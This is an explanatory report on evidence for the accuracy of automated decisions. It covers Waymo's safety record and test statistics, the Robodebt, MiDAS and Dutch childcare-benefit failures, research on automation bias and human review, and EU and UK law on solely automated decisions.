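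Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

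That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer would take about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, and a test of that length would succeed only about half the time.

These figures use a human rate that covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on every kind of road, because the researchers had in mind cars that could drive anywhere. The researchers also treat the human rate as known exactly, so the mileage is a best case. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

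Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. They also found that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are.

### What driverless taxis have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles that sounded out of reach ten years ago. Waymo's driving record is probably the largest body of evidence about any AI system that makes life-and-death decisions on its own.

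Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The table shows the main types of crash.

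| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The smallest reduction, 48%, was in front-to-rear crashes, which include those where someone else runs into the back of the taxi.

The company produced this analysis itself, though it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the earlier papers, which covered 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles and also found large reductions. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on studies of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, the taxis had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars, so the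 age of the cars explains little of the difference.

The result depends partly on Waymo's estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. But the effect of these limitations would have to be very large to cancel a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

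These results don't settle the question about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. A fleet that drove that far without a death would fall just short of the 95% standard, which requires 275 million miles with no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, because the two can have different causes.

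Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no harm. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a January incident in Austin in which a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and queried a remote human assistant about whether the signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't appear in the table above.

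A benefit agency can't easily gather evidence like Waymo's. A crash is obvious, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal until somebody checks it. Waymo also drove most of its miles carrying passengers, after it had already decided from other tests that its cars were safe enough.

### How a good result can expire

A test result applies to one version of a system, and suppliers keep changing their systems. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad that fault might be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

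Waymo's school-bus problem shows how hard it can be to establish that a system is accurate enough. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record, an online registry of cases, reports that the regulator said most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for full deployment of the corrected software. This suggests that the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the fix was useless, since the fleet had nearly a year to drive after it.

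Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many software versions. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that it evaluates every new release separately before using it. An agency using a language model can test each new version more easily, by running the same test claims through it in an afternoon.

Reusing a test weakens it, however. Suppose the agency tests 20 models on the same 240 claims, and each model has an error rate of 1.5%, which is too high. Each has less than a 3% chance of a perfect score, but if their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of them will score perfectly. The agency would then buy an inaccurate model because of its perfect score. The test is also unreliable if a model was trained on the claims, since it may have memorized the answers. This could happen if the supplier kept the claims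 or if they came from published tribunal rulings.

The people applying can change too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Trained models have the same problem, called distribution shift. Claimants may also change what they write as they learn which phrases improve their chances with the software, and a test on claims that people wrote for an officer can't measure that.

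Correlated errors can make a test result weaker evidence than it seems. The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but suppose the 240 claims came from 12 clinics, 20 from each, and doctors at each clinic fill in the form differently. If the model can read one clinic's reports, it will probably get most of that clinic's claims right. With a correlation of 0.2 between claims from the same clinic, a standard correction divides 240 by 4.8, leaving the equivalent of 50 independent claims. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.25% to about 6%, and the model could easily make a run of errors on claims from a new clinic.

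Adding a second model as a check helps less than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

### Inaccurate, or not yet shown to be accurate

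Suppose the agency tests one model on thousands of ordinary claims, and it gets 5% wrong. The agency tests a second model on 40 claims involving the rare condition, and it gets them all right. The first model is inaccurate, and although the second may be excellent, its true error rate could be anything from zero to 7.5%.

The agency shouldn't let either model decide claims alone. It needs a better model in place of the first, and more claims on which to test the second. Buying a more capable model wouldn't provide those claims. The agency has good reason to refuse even a model that has never made a mistake, because if it is wrong about the model, disabled people lose their income, and they never agreed to take that risk.

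The best argument against waiting for proof is that delay also does harm. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing self-driving cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument depends on knowing that the cars are slightly safer, which is hard to show by testing before release.

How much proof the agency needs also depends on how accurate its officers are. The 1.25% limit assumes that they get only 1% of claims wrong. If they wrongly refuse 30% of the entitled claimants with the rare condition, a model that recognises all 50 such claimants in the test is clearly better, because its rate of wrongful refusals is probably below 6%. A panel that decides the same 200 claims again can also measure how often the officers were wrong.

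## What went wrong when agencies automated such decisions, and does human review help?

The benefit agency in these examples is imaginary, but real agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have automated similar work. All three wrongly demanded money from thousands of people, and it took years to put this right. Their software worked in different ways, and officials were much more involved in some of the decisions than in others.

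### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only her annual income. Robodebt divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

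Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her annual income was A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, this calculation produces a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

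An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It was particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Robodebt did not use machine learning, so it had no training data. Its division was correct, but the case data lacked each fortnight's earnings, and it was wrong to infer them from an average. A few payslips would have supplied the missing earnings, which more past cases or a better model could not have done.

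The department left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money. Some couldn't respond to its letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department marked the files of vulnerable people who should have received more help or been left out of the scheme, but these markers often lapsed.

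In total, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. (A later statement by the prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.)

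*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

Long before then, while the scheme was still running, independent tribunal members had rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. They could overturn a debt only if the recipient appealed, and even if a recipient won, the department would go on sending the same letter to everyone else.

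### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 at a cost of $47 million. Fraud accusations rose immediately, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agency had been under financial pressure and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a policy programme.

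Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. According to the Associated Press (2017), a class action alleged that the software sent out questions and then determined that people had received improper payments. That sounds like a fixed procedure rather than a judgment learned from past cases, although how the system chose whom to question is less clear.

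The system often lacked the claimant's side of the story. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Michigan's Auditor General found many people never received notice of the accusation. People can't answer an accusation they don't know about, so their silence isn't evidence of fraud.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

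People accused of fraud had to appeal to clear their names, and the Auditor General found that only 8% of the findings were upheld on appeal. Even after Blanche Jackson won her appeal against a fraud finding, the state claimed she owed $4,000. Meanwhile, a state fund made up mostly of fines from fraud cases had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, which gave the agency less reason to look for its mistakes.

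The agency began requiring employees to check fraud findings shortly before the Auditor General published a scathing report. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

Decisions made with and without a person can also be roughly compared in Michigan. The agency reviewed about 28,000 more fraud findings that had involved some human work, and their error rate was lower but still significant. This suggests that staff prevented some mistakes, but the evidence is weak because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and the cases they handled may have been easier.

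### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Officials were involved throughout the Dutch case. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the childcare costs, according to NL Times (2020). A parliamentary committee found that an "administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported.

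The tax authority also used a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats it as a self-learning system, one that can change how it works from experience without anyone programming each change. DutchReview reported in *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* that the model was more likely to single out people with low incomes. Amnesty International says in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that the design included racial profiling and that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers.

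Selective labels could make such a model's predictions seem confirmed, because officials who mostly check the families it flags won't find the same paperwork errors in other families. But the model only helped choose whom to check. Officials then applied a harsh policy that treated a missing document as fraud, without any evidence that the parent had meant to cheat. The committee found that they gave little or no weight to individual circumstances. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), the sums that parents had to pay back could run into tens of thousands of euros, and they could neither appeal nor seek relief from the debt.

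The committee published its findings as *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, about eight years after the practice began, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, held hearings in 2023 and published *Blind voor mens en recht* in 2024.

A reviewer could have helped in a different way in each case. In Australia, the reviewer would have needed payslips, because the tax record alone couldn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In Michigan, the reviewer could have checked that the claimant had received the letter. In the Netherlands, people were already involved in the process, but they would have needed permission to treat a mistake as a mistake.

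### Human review on paper

Many governments require a person to oversee algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such policies, including proposed and existing laws, official guidance, and documents about two controversial American risk-assessment tools. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they mentioned research, they usually expressed reservations, particularly that people rely too much on algorithmic advice. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

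Human review may also not happen at all. The ICO, a UK regulator, gathered evidence about automated hiring from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Most thought they used their tools to support decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that many of these decisions had no meaningful human involvement in practice.

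In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. She makes the decision herself for the successful candidates, but for those marked red she only confirms an automated decision. The rejected candidates are the ones who most need someone to check their scores.

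Applicants also lose some protection when employers call this decision support. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't told candidates about them or set up the safeguards the law requires.

The employers volunteered to take part, and the ICO points out that this was not an audit, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy, though employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless. The ICO also didn't study whether anyone had suffered harm. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

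### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) bears on whether human review helps when the reviewer does consider every case. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

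People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as a benefit decision does.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks, two of which had these accuracy rates:

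| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds apparently also knew when to ignore the AI, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right. Across all the experiments, people working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

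A benefit agency will be most tempted to hand over decisions when the software is more accurate than its officers. In those cases, giving an officer the final say as a safeguard tends to produce worse results than using the software alone.

The experiments measured average performance, but an agency might accept a slightly worse average to prevent a few disastrous errors. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, as an agency does when it sends hard claims to officers. These showed a gain over whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the gain could easily be due to chance.

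### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, cites as the clearest experimental estimate a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the bias but fell far short of preventing it.

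Newer experiments use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

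That difference probably overstates automation bias. The doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so they may have done better because they had more help. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had useful advice on only three cases. The researchers would have needed a group with no AI advice to separate the two effects.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a cleaner method, which is to record people's own answers first and then count how often wrong advice makes them abandon a correct one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) similarly asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.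 The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the public.

Those rates cover good advice as well as bad, so changing answers less often doesn't by itself show better judgment. But the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the members of the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between the groups, but they can't prove it. The cadets had also done better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and they took part in 2025, three years after the public.

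AI advice can still influence people who know a task well. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations made participants more willing to say yes, as if they needed less evidence. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much. An agency that measured only its officers' accuracy might miss this shift.

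Reviewers also notice some errors much more easily than others. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the rules for what counts. An officer at the benefit agency would spot a wrong date of birth more often than a misapplied criterion.

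Workers made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites this as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting AI, but the workers' overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

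Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to automated advice. A literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently didn't just copy the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

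Studies of hiring also differ on whether human review helps. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time, although without AI they chose equally between groups. But in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's shortlists raised the gender-fairness score from at most 0.699 to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 they scored when they searched without AI recommendations.

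### When a reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer can fail to correct a wrong result, and she can also change a right one. Let e be the share of claims that the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct results that she wrongly changes. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose an officer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct results.

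| Software's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 93% | 37% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% |

At an error rate like the one Michigan found, this officer would prevent many false accusations, but more than a third of the decisions would still be wrong. No agency should use a system that inaccurate, with or without a reviewer. If the software is wrong less than about 1.6% of the time, the officer adds more errors than she removes. This is consistent with the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people lowered the accuracy of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

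The officer may also catch a smaller share of the software's errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has agreed with the software 500 times in a row may read the next case less closely.

The table counts both kinds of error equally. If a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment, the agency could let officers change refusals into payments but not the reverse. The officers' mistakes would then cost public money without leaving any disabled person worse off.

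### What a useful reviewer needs

A reviewer adds most when she can get information the software didn't have. She may catch a misread sentence by rereading the form, but she won't find a missing letter that way. She should be able to telephone the claimant or ask the clinic for the letter, and she should do so before the refusal takes effect. She also needs medical guidance on the rare condition. Without it, she may repeat her colleagues' old misunderstanding, with more confidence because the software's result matches hers.

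A human reviewer also needs time. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of one person's full-time work. The company bought its tool to avoid that work. The ICO saw this tension between efficiency and real human involvement most clearly when employers were rejecting people. An agency that wants both should include reviewers' hours in the cost of the system from the start.

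The officer needs more authority than the ability to change a result. If she has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the software, agreeing is easier, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that she will disagree less often. The agency could ask for a short reason either way. When she sees the same error in 30 files, she also needs someone to report it to who can stop the system. Australia's tribunal members lacked that power.

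The agency should know how often each officer overrides the software, but the override rate means little by itself. An officer who changes two results in every 1,000 may be checking excellent software, or she may be clicking "confirm" without reading. If a panel reassesses a random sample of the same claims and finds that the software was wrong about 3% of them, she should have changed about 30 in every 1,000. A high override rate doesn't prove good review either, since the officer may be changing correct results.

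Planted test cases measure officers' performance more directly. The agency takes old claims for which a panel has established the correct outcome, changes the names, attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, and mixes them in with the real work. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software really makes, because officers who catch every swapped digit may still miss most misapplied rules. The test also has to look like ordinary work, because officers who recognise it will be more careful than usual.

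Planted cases also let the agency tell officers what they missed. Officers who review real refusals seldom find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies used by Vaccaro and colleagues and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when participants also had this feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. Experiments that vary the feedback directly would be needed to show that it caused the improvement.

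Finally, officers could decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that this reduces over-reliance. It also removes most of the savings, because the officer does all the work she did before. The agency could use this method for a random sample of claims, or for groups about which it has the least evidence on the software's performance, such as people with the rare condition.

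### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that human oversight can do harm even when it catches a few errors. A legal requirement for a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency adopts software it should have rejected. When the software later harms someone, the supplier and the agency can blame the person who approved the result. At the benefit agency, that would be an officer who had a few minutes per file, a score of 0.83 and a supervisor asking about the backlog, and so had no real chance to prevent the refusal she signed.

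The reply is that this is an argument against bad review, which better design can improve. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in half the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. The rating was based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

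This is encouraging, but the improvement may have come from the three extra models rather than from better human judgment. The warnings would help less with errors that all the models share, which are likely for a rare disease that little has been written about. The trial also included far more wrong advice than a benefit agency should tolerate, and officers who see fewer errors might pay less attention to the lights.

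Green would still allow governments to use algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. This puts the responsibility on the people who chose the system, who have more power over its errors than the officer does.

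The benefit agency's written justification should include the share of planted errors its officers catch, measured under a normal workload. If the agency hasn't measured this, it should judge the software as though nobody were checking it.

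## When does the law forbid a decision made solely by a machine?

Suppose the benefit agency finds that its officers catch few of the software's errors and considers letting the software decide alone. In the European Union, it would first need a legal exception, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, generally bans such decisions.

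### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The preamble's examples of a similar effect are hiring without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The article covers every kind of automation, so a formula as simple as Robodebt's division by 26 can fall under it.

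An organisation may still let software decide if one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. When a law authorises the decision, that law must set the safeguards, so they vary by country.

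The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. Even if one of the three exceptions applies, the decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest that has a basis in law. A disability claim consists mostly of health data. The agency could hardly rely on consent, because a claimant who needs the money cannot realistically refuse and, according to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do. The agency would therefore need a parliament to authorize the automation by statute.

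The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit-checking company had actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A letter from the benefit agency that gave only a score of 0.83 would not meet this requirement.

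### When a score is itself the decision

Many organisations would say that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice considered this argument in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the company explained its method only in outline, because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

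The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

The Court worried that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in people's protection. If only the lender had made a decision, applicants would have had no one to ask about their score, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, wouldn't have had to. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never complains. It left the German court to decide whether German law had authorised SCHUFA's scoring, though it had serious doubts about that law.

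The same reasoning could apply to the benefit agency if it bought scores from a supplier. If officers refused nearly every claim that scored above the cut-off, the supplier's score might well count as the decision, even though an officer signed each letter. But the Court didn't say how closely decisions have to follow a score before someone is drawing strongly on it. Officers who read each file properly might also agree with the score if it was very accurate. The agency could test this by having officers decide a sample of claims without seeing the scores. If they granted many claims that they would normally refuse, the score had been determining the decisions.

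### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of the article on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of circumstances in which an organisation may make one, based on the three existing exceptions to that right. The Commission also wanted to make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

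The second change matters more than it may seem. A bank could almost always ask an employee to read a loan application, so under a strict reading of "necessary", the contract exception would almost never apply. European regulators' guidelines from 2018 lean toward this reading, since they say that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. But if the bank may automate whenever that is quicker or cheaper, the requirement hardly limits it.

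In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. AK Europa is the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

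The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, at first seemed to agree with the critics, and its first draft apparently removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026 the Council's Presidency, then held by Cyprus, brought part of the proposal back. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the right, the prohibition and the three limited exceptions. The compromise would change the meaning of "necessary" only in the preamble, by saying that an automated decision can qualify even if a human could also make it.

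The compromise therefore gives businesses the looser reading of the contract exception but keeps the ban as the starting point. This could make a real difference for a bank, but it would change nothing for the benefit agency, which doesn't pay statutory benefits under a contract. BSA, a software-industry group, and others still complained that the Presidency's texts deleted key proposals for simplifying the GDPR, although that complaint wasn't specifically about Article 22.

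None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes that position without mentioning automated decisions, so the April wording may not have survived. In the European Parliament, two committees produced a joint draft in June that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A law firm's update of 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), says that negotiations can begin once Parliament adopts its position. The original Article 22 applies until the two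 institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

### Britain allows most automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. They let an organisation automate most kinds of significant decision as long as it has safeguards.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
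|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Any legal basis for using the data except "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Sensitive data | One of those three exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus either a contract that requires the decision or legal authority for it |
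| Right to human intervention | Required for contract and consent; otherwise the authorising law sets the safeguards | Required in general, with exceptions for the police |

Recognised legitimate interests are purposes Parliament has approved in advance, and an organisation relying on them doesn't have to weigh the effect on the people concerned. The exclusion makes sense because otherwise nobody would have considered the person at any stage.

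The safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decisions it has made about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't require any of this to happen before a decision takes effect, so an agency could stop a claimant's money first and hear her objection later, unless the government uses its power under the Act to add a rule about timing.

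The British permission is of limited use to a disability-benefit agency, because most of its decisions use health data. For those decisions, the agency would need consent or legal authority, much as it would in the EU. The Social Security Act 1998 might provide that authority, since it lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The agency would also have to show a substantial public interest. The permission matters more to employers, landlords and lenders that don't use sensitive data. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that fully automated hiring remains significantly more constrained in the EU.

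### How much human involvement is enough

In the UK, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful, and they could use this power to either exclude or allow token reviews.

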